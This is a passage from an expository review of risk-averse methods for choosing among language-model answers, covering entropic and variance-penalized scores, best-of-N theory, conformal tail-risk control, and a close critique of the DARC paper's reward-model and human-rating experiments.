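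The lower-bound rule has the better guarantee when raters agree about the best answer. Maurer and Pontil prove a result of this kind. If some best option has no variance, the shortfall of their method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and they give a case in which the shortfall from choosing by the mean shrinks no faster than 1/√n. There is no similar guarantee when raters disagree about the best answer, as they may well do on prompts where tastes differ.

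This penalty shrinks as ratings accumulate, because λ is proportional to 1/√n. Suppose larger panels split over A and C in the same proportions as the five raters. The lower-bound rule ranks C above A until the panel reaches about 800 people, and then it ranks A above C because A has the higher mean. The entropic rule at β = 0.1 scores A at 7.81 and C at 8.09 for any panel size, so it always ranks C higher. Zou and colleagues draw the same distinction, treating the first penalty as an allowance for estimation error and the second as an allowance for risk aversion. Both penalties lower the rank of divisive answers when there are few raters, so an experiment with five raters can't show which of the two allowances was responsible.

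### A chi-squared adversary

The mean-minus-spread formula also has a worst-case reading. As with the entropic rule, an adversary reweights the raters to lower an answer's average score, but here the chi-squared divergence limits how far the weights can move. If the adversary changes rater i's weight from 1/n to qᵢ, the relative change is gᵢ = nqᵢ − 1. The divergence is the average of gᵢ², and it cannot exceed a radius ρ.

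The changes gᵢ average to zero, because the weights still add up to 1. The reweighted mean is therefore

μ + average of gᵢ(Rᵢ − μ)

where μ is the panel's mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second part can't be lower than −√ρ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the panel's ratings (dividing by n). This gives

robust mean ≥ μ − √ρ σ

The adversary reaches this limit by choosing gᵢ = −√ρ (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, which takes weight from raters in proportion to how far their scores exceed the mean. But no rater's weight can go below zero, so gᵢ can't be less than −1, and the formula is exact only if no score is more than σ/√ρ above the mean. Otherwise it understates the robust mean. Zou and colleagues' condition also concerns scores above the mean, although they give outliers far below the mean as an example of what breaks the formula.

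Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derived the same condition for losses, with the direction reversed. They also proved that, in the notation used here, the exact robust mean exceeds the formula by at most (b − a)ρ. If the radius shrinks like 1/n, this gap soon becomes negligible as the number of raters grows. With five raters, the radius that matches λ = 1.456 is about 2.65, so the limit on the gap is 26 points, more than the whole scale.

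Duchi and Namkoong were interested in training models, where a penalty on the standard deviation can create a hard optimization problem with many local minima. The robust mean avoids this problem. Choosing among a few finished answers involves no such difficulty, and a computer can calculate the exact robust mean almost instantly, so there is little reason to use the shortcut formula where it fails.

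### When a higher rating lowers the score

That failure occurs in the table. With λ = 2, the mean-minus-spread rule selects D, which scores 7.00, over C, which scores 4.91, even though no rater prefers D to C. The rule also ranks D above B, although four raters prefer B and the fifth rates the two equally.

This result arises because the formula allows the adversary's weights to be negative. A λ of 2 corresponds to a radius of ρ = 5, but the formula is exact for C only up to ρ = 0.67. A result of 4.91 requires a weight of −0.35 on each of the two raters who scored C a 10, so higher scores from them would lower C's result. If weights must be zero or more, the worst possible mean is 7 for C, B and D alike.

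The same rule gives A a score of 1.24, although nobody rated it below 2. The variance penalty also leads to both mistakes when β is large, but the entropic value can't lead to either because all its weights are positive.

Even with a large panel and the λ from the confidence bound, an answer's score can fall when raters raise their ratings. Suppose 500 people all rate an answer 7, and some then raise their rating to 10. With five candidate answers, the score falls unless at least 11 people do so. The same is true with 5,000 raters, though the fall is tiny. The first few changed ratings increase the standard deviation so sharply that the smaller λ for a larger panel doesn't offset the increase.

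Some of DARC's settings share this flaw. Besides the premium controls, Zou and colleagues propose DARC-ε, which considers the candidates whose entropic value is within ε of the highest and selects the one with the smallest standard deviation. At β = 1, B has an entropic value of 7.70 and D has 7.00, so with ε = 0.75 the rule chooses D. The rule does at least limit the loss of entropic value to ε.

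A valid confidence bound can avoid this defect. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports that a bound due to Anderson is usually much tighter than Maurer and Pontil's. Anderson's bound uses a confidence band around the whole distribution of ratings and doesn't estimate the variance. A simple version replaces the top √(ln(K/δ)/(2n)) share of the ratings with zeros, the bottom of the scale, and takes the mean. With five candidates and five raters, that share is 68%. The resulting bounds are 2.37 for B, 2.25 for both C and D, and 1.61 for A. These bounds are low but valid, and raising a rating can never reduce them.

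In this example, Anderson's bound ranks answers by the average of their lowest 32% of ratings. The average of the worst X% of outcomes is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. As the panel grows, the bound counts a smaller share of ratings as zeros, and its ranking approaches that of the plain mean. A developer worried only about having few raters could use this rule and avoid the problems of a spread penalty.

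### Estimating the entropic value from few ratings

The defense of the simple penalty is that a small sample supports only simple estimates. Hahami and colleagues recommend a variance penalty for small ensembles and point out that the entropic formula is biased in small samples. On average it overestimates the true value, because a sample that misses the low scores raises the estimate by more than a sample with extra low scores reduces it.

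The bias can be large. Suppose 80% of all users would rate an answer 10 and the rest would rate it 2. At β = 1 the true entropic value is 3.61, but estimates from panels of five random users average 5.50, mainly because a third of the panels include no one who rates the answer 2, so their estimate is 10. The corresponding simple penalty, the mean minus half the sample variance, averages 3.28 and so has much less bias.

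But the simple penalty also varies more from panel to panel. With two dissenters on the panel, its value is −2.8, below any possible rating. Its root-mean-square error is 5.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the entropic formula. At β = 0.1 the two are almost the same, and the entropic bias is only 0.15 points. In this example, at least, small samples are a better reason to use a milder β than to use the simple penalty.

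### Pessimism about a single reward model

A reward model may give each answer only one score, so there is no spread to penalize. Theorists have studied how much any selection method can do about errors in that score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each answer has a true quality that the developer can't see. It measures the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between score and true quality over the answers the language model normally writes.

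They then compare the selected answer with the output of a better language model, the comparator. The comparison depends on coverage, or how readily the original model writes the comparator's answers. The coverage coefficient C is calculated by dividing the comparator's probability of writing each answer by the original model's, then averaging this ratio over the comparator's answers. If excellent answers make up 1% of the original model's output and the comparator writes only those, in the same proportions, C is 100.

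Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method there are cases where the expected quality is at least ¼√C ε below the comparator's. This is because the reward model's error can be small on average but large on some answers. If all of the error falls on the excellent 1% of answers, the typical error there is 10ε, and no method that relies on the scores can correct for it.

For best-of-N, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

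R × C/N + √N × ε

leaving out constants and logarithms, where R is the largest possible quality score. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, which shrinks the first term, but over-optimization makes the second term grow. The best choice of N gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). For small errors this is much worse than ε, for example 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases no choice of N does better.

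Best-of-N does nearly match the ¼√C ε limit under a stricter condition, uniform coverage, which limits the largest ratio as well as the average. In the 1% example, both the largest and average ratios are 100. The largest can be much higher than the average if the comparator occasionally gives an answer that the original model almost never gives. For example, if the comparator usually behaves like the original but gives one answer 0.1% of the time, and the original gives that answer once in ten million attempts, the average ratio is about 11 and the largest is 10,000.

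Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, generates N answers and uses a caution parameter to set a score threshold. It gives zero weight to answers below the threshold and weights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. It then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights, instead of always taking the top-scoring answer. Suppose the model writes four answers equally often, with scores of 8.4, 8.2, 7.8 and 7.0. With the parameter at 0.1, the method picks the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. With the parameter at 1, the probabilities are about 39%, 34%, 24% and 4%.

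These weights maximize the expected score minus a chi-squared penalty. The penalty is for moving away from the language model's usual answers, not for reweighting raters, so it resembles the robust mean only mathematically. With the right caution parameter, the method's shortfall matches the √C ε limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows, whereas best-of-N eventually does. But the right setting depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know. The paper's main comparison used a tuned caution parameter but a fixed pool of 8,192 answers for best-of-N, and even so the method's advantage was often not statistically significant. This may be because answers to the test tasks were simply right or wrong, which makes the two kinds of coverage coincide.

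A year later, Sriraman and Block reached a more favorable verdict on best-of-N, although Block worked on both papers. They point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly outperformed InferenceTimePessimism in practice, either in quality or in the number of answers it needed. In their own analysis, they replaced expected quality with win-rate as the objective and measured error as the chance that the reward model misorders two random answers from the language model (a tie in only the model's scores or only the true quality counts as half). This measure doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Under these definitions, they prove that the shortfall of tuned best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best any method can achieve.

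The two results are compatible. Best-of-N does poorly on expected quality in cases where rare answers have a true quality very different from their score. Missing one of these answers can lower quality by many points but hardly changes how often the selected answer wins. Sriraman and Block also prove that, for the same reason, InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than another method on win-rate.

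Best-of-N still deteriorates in their setting if N is too large. To correct this, they propose picking at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and M = 20, that means choosing one of the 50 highest-scoring answers. M then controls how strongly the choice depends on the scores, and generating more candidates no longer worsens the guarantee.

Both papers give each answer a single true quality without specifying what that means when users disagree. A developer could define quality as the average rating across all users or as the entropic value of their ratings. The theorems would apply to either definition, so they don't provide a basis for choosing between them.

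### Limiting the worst outcomes with human ratings

A developer can also use human ratings to limit bad outcomes. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal methods, which use labeled examples to calibrate a system without assuming that its scores are accurate. Its main example is toxicity, where a program can score every answer but people can rate only some.

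The developer draws a random set of prompts, generates several answers to each, and has people rate them all. For each possible cutoff, the procedure keeps the answers with a machine toxicity score below it and records the worst human rating among them. Raising the cutoff never lowers this worst rating. The procedure then estimates the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, for instance the average over the worst 10% of prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error. It chooses the highest cutoff for which this total, and the total for every lower cutoff, stays within the developer's limit. The system can then show users any answer that scores below the chosen cutoff, and it declines to respond if there is none.

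The true CVaR then stays within the limit with a stated probability, such as 95%. This holds no matter how poorly the machine scores match human judgment, though the system declines more often when the match is poor. The main theorem is asymptotic, so it holds exactly only as the number of rated prompts approaches infinity. Chen and colleagues also describe more conservative bounds for finite samples.

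The limit applies across prompts, not across people. In the toxicity example, an answer's human rating can be an average over up to ten annotators, so an answer that deeply offends one in ten can have a mild rating and pass. To protect that person, a developer could replace the average with the harshest annotator's rating or a randomly chosen annotator's rating. The calibration would work the same way, but the system would probably decline more often.

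The guarantee also assumes that future prompts resemble the rated ones. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption by adjusting the cutoff after every round. Even if an opponent chooses the prompts, the CVaR over T rounds exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, so halving that amount takes four times as many rounds. But the developer needs feedback on the losses in every round, which is hard to get if the losses are human ratings.

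## Experiments scored by reward models

The theorems don't establish how much pessimism to use, or whether it helps at all when the scores come from a reward model. The easiest way to find out is to have a reward model pick answers under each rule and then compare the scores of the selected answers, which requires no raters and can cover thousands of answers. But if the same reward model picks and grades the answers, an error that gets a bad answer selected also gets it a good grade. Experiments are more informative when the grades come from another source, such as a second reward model or an answer key.

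### How DARC selects an answer

DARC's automated experiments have no human ratings, so they get several scores for each answer by rewording it. The procedure has four steps for each prompt.

1. The language model writes 16 candidate answers.
2. A rewriting model rewords each candidate eight times. It may change wording and formatting but not facts, and simple checks reject any rewording that alters a number, date or name or changes the length by more than 10%.
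3. A reward model scores the original and the rewordings, which gives nine scores per candidate.
4. DARC clips the scores to between −10 and 10, computes each candidate's entropic value with β = 1, and selects one candidate.

The plain version selects the candidate with the highest entropic value. DARC-ε selects the candidate with the least spread among those within 0.25 points of the highest value.

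DARC-τ caps the risk premium, and Zou and colleagues set the cap separately for each pool, at the 25th percentile of that pool's premiums, so about four of the 16 candidates always qualify. DARC-τ therefore keeps the four least disputed candidates even if all 16 are highly disputed, and discards the other 12 even if there is little disagreement about any of them. A developer who wants to rule out answers above some absolute level of disagreement would need a fixed τ.

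The description of DARC-τ is also inconsistent. In the main text, DARC-τ picks the qualifying candidate with the highest entropic value, but in the appendix on settings it picks the one with the highest mean. The second version is less cautious because a qualifying candidate's spread no longer lowers its score.

Zou and colleagues report that eight rewordings per candidate add only 2% to the running time, from 9.49 to 9.68 seconds per prompt. This increase seems to include the time to score the rewordings but not the time to write them. With 16 candidates there are 128 rewordings per prompt, and if a language model of similar size writes them, it produces eight times as much text as the candidates contain.

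### Why β = 1 is close to a worst-case rule

The entropic value can be at most ln(n)/β above the lowest score that any version of the answer received, a gap of only 2.2 points when n = 9 scores and β = 1.

A gap of 2.2 points is small compared with the spread of scores for answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to one set of test questions. The nine scores of the answer chosen by mean reranking had an average standard deviation of 6.5 points. If nine scores follow a bell curve with that spread, the lowest is typically almost 10 points below the mean. The entropic value is then close to the lowest score, and the other eight scores hardly affect it.

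For example, suppose eight versions of an answer score 6 and one rewording scores −2. The mean is 5.1, but the entropic value is 0.2. DARC would prefer an answer that scored 1 in all nine versions, even though the first answer scored higher in eight of the nine. That preference may be reasonable if the −2 reveals a real flaw, but all nine versions are supposed to mean the same thing.

Zou and colleagues also varied β and found that the benefits rose quickly as β increased, then leveled off. One would expect this from a rule approaching its worst-case limit, where raising β further changes little.

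### Results on two benchmarks

The main automated experiment used answers from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two standard test sets of open-ended questions and instructions. The table gives the average reward of the selected answers, followed by the average standard deviation of their scores across rewordings.

| Rule | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval | Qwen, MT-Bench | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
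|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reranking | 4.53 / 6.50 | 4.52 / 7.46 | 4.09 / 3.54 | 3.29 / 3.11 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 4.18 / 5.86 | 4.12 / 6.24 | 3.84 / 3.10 | 3.14 / 2.68 |
| RBoN | 4.43 / 5.62 | 4.31 / 5.82 | 3.93 / 3.22 | 3.17 / 2.71 |
| DARC | 4.46 / 5.41 | 4.25 / 5.67 | 4.01 / 3.14 | 3.14 / 2.66 |
| DARC-τ | 4.42 / 5.45 | 4.49 / 6.21 | 3.94 / 2.99 | 3.12 / 2.48 |
| DARC-ε | 4.46 / 5.29 | 4.38 / 5.60 | 3.96 / 2.96 | 3.18 / 2.36 |

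DARC-ε reduced the spread by 16% to 25% compared with mean reranking, and it lost between 0.07 and 0.14 points of average reward. Average length stayed almost the same, so DARC-ε was not simply choosing shorter answers. (Some of the reported average lengths exceed the stated limit of 320 tokens per answer, so either the limit or the way of counting must have differed from the description.)

The size of the spread suggests that it mostly reflects errors in the reward model. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 6.5 points means that raters would pick the higher-scoring answer more than 99% of the time. Few people would change their opinion that much because of a paraphrase. In this experiment, then, DARC mainly steers toward answers that the reward model scores consistently, which doesn't establish that people also agree more about those answers.

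Two other rules in the table make DARC's improvement look less impressive. Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, applies mean reranking to a random subset of the pool, with the subset's size drawn from a Poisson distribution. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, chooses the average size so that selection stays below the point where reward hacking begins. The rule doesn't use the spread, yet it reduced the spread by 10% to 16%. One explanation is that the top-scoring candidate often has unstable scores, so any rule that sometimes picks a different one will lower the average spread. However, Best-of-Poisson lost more reward than DARC-ε in all four columns.

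The reported spread for RBoN (regularized best-of-N) is 9% to 22% lower than for mean reranking, which is harder to explain. RBoN adds a small bonus for answers to which the language model assigns high probability. Zou and colleagues set the weight of this bonus to 0.02, so a difference of one unit in average log-probability per token changes a candidate's score by only 0.02 points. Because a rewording can move a score by several points, RBoN should pick nearly the same answers as ranking by reward alone. Something other than the bonus probably accounts for most of the difference in spread, such as ranking by the original's score instead of the average over rewordings. If so, RBoN may be the fairer comparison for DARC-ε, whose spread is only 4% to 13% lower than RBoN's.

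DARC's gains were larger on the 20% of prompts where mean reranking had chosen the answers with the most spread. On these prompts, DARC-ε cut the spread by 20% to 31%. Part of this reduction comes from how the subset was chosen. If a prompt is included because one rule happened to pick an answer with high spread, almost any other rule will tend to pick one with less. Best-of-Poisson, for example, cut the spread by 15% to 25% on the same prompts.

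Zou and colleagues also combined DARC-ε with language models retrained to tolerate mislabeled preference data. The spread still fell, but usually by less. For one such version of Llama on MT-Bench, the spread fell from 5.96 to 5.65, and reward fell by 0.07 points.

### The Tradeoff score

Zou and colleagues summarize these results with a score called Tradeoff, the average reward minus about twice the spread. DARC-ε has the highest Tradeoff of the selection rules in all four columns. On Llama's MT-Bench answers, for example, it raises Tradeoff from −8.47 to −6.12.

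But Tradeoff subtracts the same spread that DARC-ε uses to choose its answer, and a rule designed to reduce spread will usually do well on a score that penalizes it. Of the 2.35-point gain in the example, the smaller spread contributes 2.42 points and the lower reward takes away 0.07. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that Tradeoff is partly aligned with the selection objective. They treat it as a supporting diagnostic and rely mainly on held-out human ratings.

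DARC-ε stayed in first place when the factor of two was halved or doubled, so the exact weight doesn't matter much. But every version of the score still rewards low spread. Someone who cared only about average reward would choose mean reranking over DARC in all four columns.

### Six rules on a larger model

The most useful automated comparison covers several risk-averse rules. It used AlpacaEval prompts, a different reward model and answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The last column shows each rule's average reward on the 10% of prompts where it did worst.

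| Rule | Average reward | Spread | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reranking | **6.31** | 3.14 | 5.11 |
| CVaR | 5.73 | 3.01 | 5.16 |
| Lower confidence bound | 5.81 | 2.83 | 5.23 |
| DARC | 5.92 | 2.73 | 5.38 |
| DARC-τ | 6.11 | 2.71 | 5.43 |
| DARC-ε | 6.18 | **2.53** | **5.51** |

The CVaR rule ranks each answer by the average of its lowest 10% of scores. Each answer has nine scores here, so CVaR uses only the lowest one and is the same as the worst-case rule. It lost 0.58 points of average reward and gained only 0.05 on the worst prompts. Plain DARC, which stays close to the worst case at β = 1, lost 0.39 and gained 0.27. DARC-ε had the best trade-off in the table, losing 0.13 and gaining 0.40.

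On the 20% of prompts with the most spread, average reward was 5.67 for mean reranking, 5.49 for DARC-ε and between 5.39 and 5.44 for the others. DARC-ε again had the lowest spread, at 3.67 compared with 5.21 for mean reranking.

The last column has a problem, however. Mean reranking chooses the candidate with the highest mean reward on every prompt. If the table reported the same scores that the rules used to choose, no other rule could beat mean reranking on any prompt, and so none could beat it on the worst 10%, but all five other rules do. The confidence-bound rule has a similar problem. It chooses the candidate with the highest mean minus a multiple of the spread, so on the same scores no rule could have both a higher average reward and a lower spread than it does, but all three versions of DARC have both.

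The reported rewards must therefore come from a second set of scores. Zou and colleagues write that they evaluate on held-out samples. This makes sense for human raters, because one group can select and another can evaluate, but they don't explain what the held-out samples are when one reward model supplies all the scores. If they are scores of fresh rewordings, the last column is mildly encouraging, because it would mean that cautious rules avoid answers whose first scores were too high by luck. The table gives no confidence intervals, so differences of a tenth of a point between rules may be due to chance.

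Qwen2.5-14B is also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The other experiments in this section select among answers from models released by 2025, none with more than about 30 billion parameters. A stronger model might produce fewer bad answers, which would leave a cautious rule less to protect against.

### Several reward models at once

Rewording an answer tests how consistently one reward model scores it, but it can't reveal an error that affects every version's score. If the reward model scores flattery too highly and all nine versions flatter the user, all nine scores will be too high and the spread will be small. Zou and colleagues propose adding rewordings that remove flattery, padding and rigid formatting, so that the score changes if it depended on them. They also propose using several reward models.

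With several reward models, DARC first computes an entropic value V₁ to V_M for each of the M models, from that model's own scores of the rewordings. It then combines them with the same kind of formula:

combined value = −(1/γ) ln[ (exp(−γV₁) + … + exp(−γV_M)) / M ]

This is a soft minimum, in which a larger γ gives more weight to the lowest value. If three reward models score an answer 1.0, 0.8 and −0.6, the average is 0.40, and the soft minimum is 0.13 at γ = 1 and −0.49 at γ = 10.

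DARC handles the other quantities more strictly, using the largest risk premium and the largest standard deviation from any reward model. Under DARC-τ, one reward model with erratic scores can therefore disqualify an answer that the others score consistently.

With several reward models, DARC standardizes each model's scores within each pool to have a standard deviation of 1, which makes β = 1 much less pessimistic. The value can still be up to 2.2 above the lowest score, which is now more than two standard deviations, so the rule behaves much more like a mean with a moderate penalty.

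When the scores from three reward models were combined, DARC-ε's answers scored higher than those from mean reranking on 296 of 500 prompts, about the same on 168 and lower on 36. DARC-ε also had more wins than losses under each reward model separately, by 248 to 57, 257 to 49 and 191 to 81. But the same three models both selected and graded the answers. The baseline also can't have chosen the top candidate by any of the reported scores, because no other candidate could then have beaten it on that score. These results are evidence that DARC-ε finds answers that all three models score highly, but not that the answers are better.

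Researchers had tested penalties on ensembles of reward models before DARC. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Selecting answers by their lowest score in the ensemble, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, almost eliminated over-optimization in best-of-N sampling.

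In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic. They found that ensembles worked better when the members differed from the start of pretraining, not just in the final preference training, but some reward hacking remained even then because all the members made similar errors. Nine rewordings scored by one reward model have even more in common than the members of an ensemble.

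A single language model can also provide a distribution of scores. When developers ask a model to grade an answer from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each grade, and they usually keep only the most probable one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of the distribution matched human preferences better than the most probable grade did, and that risk-averse summaries often improved the match further. Asking the judge to reason before grading tended to concentrate the distribution on almost a single grade, leaving little variation for a risk-averse rule to take into account.

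### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Reward models are most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those they were trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes such answers without measuring disagreement. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations for an answer. The network is trained only on typical answers from the language model, so its error is larger on unusual ones. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

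The name comes from reinforcement learning, where designers use the same prediction error as a bonus to make a system explore unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues use it as a penalty instead.

These experiments tested cautious selection on Llama-3.2-3B's answers to three sets of reasoning problems and graded the selected answers for correctness. The table shows the highest accuracy at any candidate pool size, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

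| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

This is stronger evidence than DARC's automated tests, because correctness doesn't depend on the reward model. With large pools of candidate answers, the reward model alone did badly, and on BigBench-Hard it almost always picked a wrong answer. Subtracting the penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. The small network had been trained only on GSM8K problems, so the penalty also helped on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

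The most surprising result is in the last column, where choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward beat the combined rule on two of the three sets. On those two sets, using the reward model seems to have made the choices worse. Typical answers may also be correct fairly often on problems with one right answer. Choosing the most typical answer would work poorly for open-ended requests, because the most typical of 512 poems is unlikely to be the one people like best.

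On GSM8K, the penalty worked much less well when the network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activations. The best accuracy with 512 candidates was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the activations.

DARC's experiments include a rule called Caution, which lowered spread somewhat less than DARC-ε. On Llama's MT-Bench answers, for example, it had an average reward of 4.09 and a spread of 5.43. This version of Caution differs from the method Yu and colleagues tested, so its results don't show how the original method compares with DARC. Zou and colleagues trained a classifier to tell normal answers from corrupted ones and from answers to other prompts, then subtracted from the reward the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is abnormal. With the default weight, this penalty can't exceed one point of reward.

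### Simulated groups of raters

None of these experiments represents people who want different things. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by using simple scoring rules to simulate three groups of raters. One group prefers detailed answers, another prefers short ones, and the third prefers answers that hedge and consider several perspectives.

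Their method uses a table of probabilities that raters prefer one candidate to another, rather than a score for each answer, so it can represent cyclic preferences. It chooses the probability of showing each candidate so that the win rate stays high even if an adversary picks the strongest competing strategy and alters the preference table within a KL limit. The baseline, NashMD, is also optimized against the strongest competing strategy but treats the preference table as certain.

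In the main selection experiment, a language model wrote eight continuations for each of 8,000 openings of film reviews. Both methods assumed that the three groups were the same size. Ahmed and colleagues then drew 600 other mixtures of the groups at random and counted how often the robust method's choices were preferred overall. The smallest KL limit on these mixtures allows one group to grow from 33% to about 49% of raters, and the largest allows it to reach about 82%.

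The robust method won under at least 77% of the mixtures in every setting. With the mildest robustness setting, it won under 98.6% of them for small shifts and 84.4% for large ones. Stronger settings did worse, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that hedging harder had no benefit in this experiment.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because they show how many mixtures favor the robust method but not by how much. A preference of 50.1% counts as a full win, and so does a tie, so a method identical to the baseline would get 100%. This may partly explain why the mildest setting, which should differ least from the baseline, got the highest figures. The experiment does show that a little robustness seldom made results worse when the groups' sizes changed.

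A smaller experiment measured the robust method's benefit on 60 artificial problems, each with three answers, preferences that formed a cycle, and one almost even comparison. When the real shift was as large as the one the method was designed for, the method raised the worst-case value on all 60 problems, by an average of 0.016 to 0.049 on a scale where a win counts as 1. When the method was designed for the largest shift but the real one was small, it did worse than the baseline on average.

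Ahmed and colleagues also retrained a small language model to summarize posts and had three outside language models judge the results on 1,000 prompts. The robust version won between 58% and 73% of comparisons in five of six tests and 49% in the sixth. None of the judges was used in training, so this is a fairer test than scoring answers with the same model that selected them. But the experiment tested retraining, so it doesn't show that a robust rule would choose better from a fixed pool of answers.

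### When pessimism favors generic answers

A risk-averse rule can also protect against bad outcomes by choosing a noncommittal answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) found this problem in a language model that tutors students in mathematics.

Good tutors may respond to the same mistake in different ways, such as asking a probing question, pointing to the error or explaining the solution. The system therefore estimates a probability for each teaching strategy, and a language model rates each candidate response under each strategy. The Bayes rule picks the response with the highest average rating, weighted by these probabilities. The worst-case rule forms a set of plausible strategies, built to include the right one about 95% of the time, and picks the response whose lowest rating within that set is highest.

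An invented example shows how the two rules can differ. Suppose the system gives a 90% chance that the student needs a focused question and a 10% chance that a generic remark is appropriate. A sharp question about the student's error scores 5 under the first strategy and 1 under the second, while a vague "Can you check your work?" scores 3 and 2. The weighted averages are 4.6 for the sharp question and 2.9 for the vague one, so the Bayes rule picks the sharp question. Once both strategies are in the set, the worst-case rule ignores their probabilities and compares only each question's lowest score, 1 for the sharp question and 2 for the vague one, so it picks the vague question.

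In the experiment, each rule chose from 32 responses, and a separate reward model for teaching quality graded the chosen response. Choosing at random, which is equivalent to generating only one response, scored 0.858 on average. The Bayes rule raised this to 0.892, but the worst-case rule lowered it to 0.809, and its choices beat random ones in only 39% of comparisons.

Daheim and Gurevych trace the problem to two strategies, giving generic replies and telling students the solution. Responses tend to score lowest under these strategies, and the plausible sets included them more than half the time. The worst-case rule therefore often selected the response that best suited a poor strategy. The sets were also large, containing 77% of all strategies on average, because the strategy predictor was right only 47% of the time.

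A second experiment, on reviews of scientific papers, had mixed results. The uncertainty was about the score a paper deserves. Each rule chose from 64 reviews, and a reward model graded them from 1 to 4 on four qualities, including actionable advice for the papers' authors. With reviews by Mistral 3.2 of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, the grade for actionable advice was 1.92 for random choice, 2.13 for the worst-case rule and 2.26 for the Bayes rule. With Qwen3 on the same papers, the worst-case rule did best on the other three qualities. On a second collection of papers, the worst-case rule lowered Qwen3's grade for actionable advice from 1.48 to 1.35.

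Both experiments involve uncertainty about strategies or scores, not raters, so their results don't transfer directly to DARC. But at β = 1, DARC's main rule is also nearly a worst-case rule, and it could favor bland answers in the same way if a few low scores come from objections that any specific answer would provoke. Zou and colleagues checked average length, but that wouldn't reveal the problem, since a generic answer can be as long as a specific one. A milder β reduces the risk because it keeps some weight on the answers' higher scores.

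The two papers also differ on the effect of larger pools. Zou and colleagues found that DARC-ε's advantage over mean reranking grew with the number of candidates, with diminishing returns. Daheim and Gurevych increased the pool from 16 to 192 reviews and found that the Bayes rule kept improving, while the worst-case rule tended to get worse. The grading may explain part of the difference. Zou and colleagues measured the advantage partly by Tradeoff, which rewards the low spread that DARC-ε selects for, whereas Daheim and Gurevych graded with a reward model they had not used to choose the reviews.

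## Experiments rated by people

Scores from reward models can't show whether people prefer the answers a cautious rule selects, so Zou and colleagues also had people rate the answers. Among the selection rules, DARC-ε got the highest average rating and mean reranking the lowest. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of how the rules made their choices, and some of its tables contradict each other.

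### How people rated the answers

Five people rated each answer from 0 to 10 for overall quality, which included helpfulness, correctness, clarity and safety. A written guide gave sample answers for representative scores. The raters saw answers in random order and didn't know which rule had selected them, so they couldn't favor DARC.

Zou and colleagues recruited raters with diverse backgrounds to capture real differences in preference, but their quality control partly worked against this. Raters first scored practice answers and got feedback so that they would use the scale in similar ways. During the study, about one item in ten either tested attention or had a reference score set by the researchers. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the reference score by more than a point on over a fifth of the items that had one, and had other people redo the ratings. This removes careless raters,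 but it can also remove careful raters whose tastes differ from the researchers'. The remaining ratings probably show less disagreement than real users would.

### Results

The spread in this table is the average standard deviation of the ratings people gave an answer. The last column is each rule's average rating on the 10% of prompts where it did worst.

| Rule | Average rating | Spread | Worst 10% of prompts |
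|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reranking | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | **8.08** | **0.55** | **7.62** |

Compared with mean reranking, DARC-ε raised the average rating by 0.52 points, reduced the spread by 18% and raised the rating on the worst tenth of prompts by 0.89 points. The last column averages each answer's ratings before selecting the worst prompts, so it measures how well a rule avoids answers with low average ratings, not how well it protects individual raters. An answer rated 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 averages 7.6, which hides the one low rating. Counting very low individual ratings would better test whether a rule protects dissenters.

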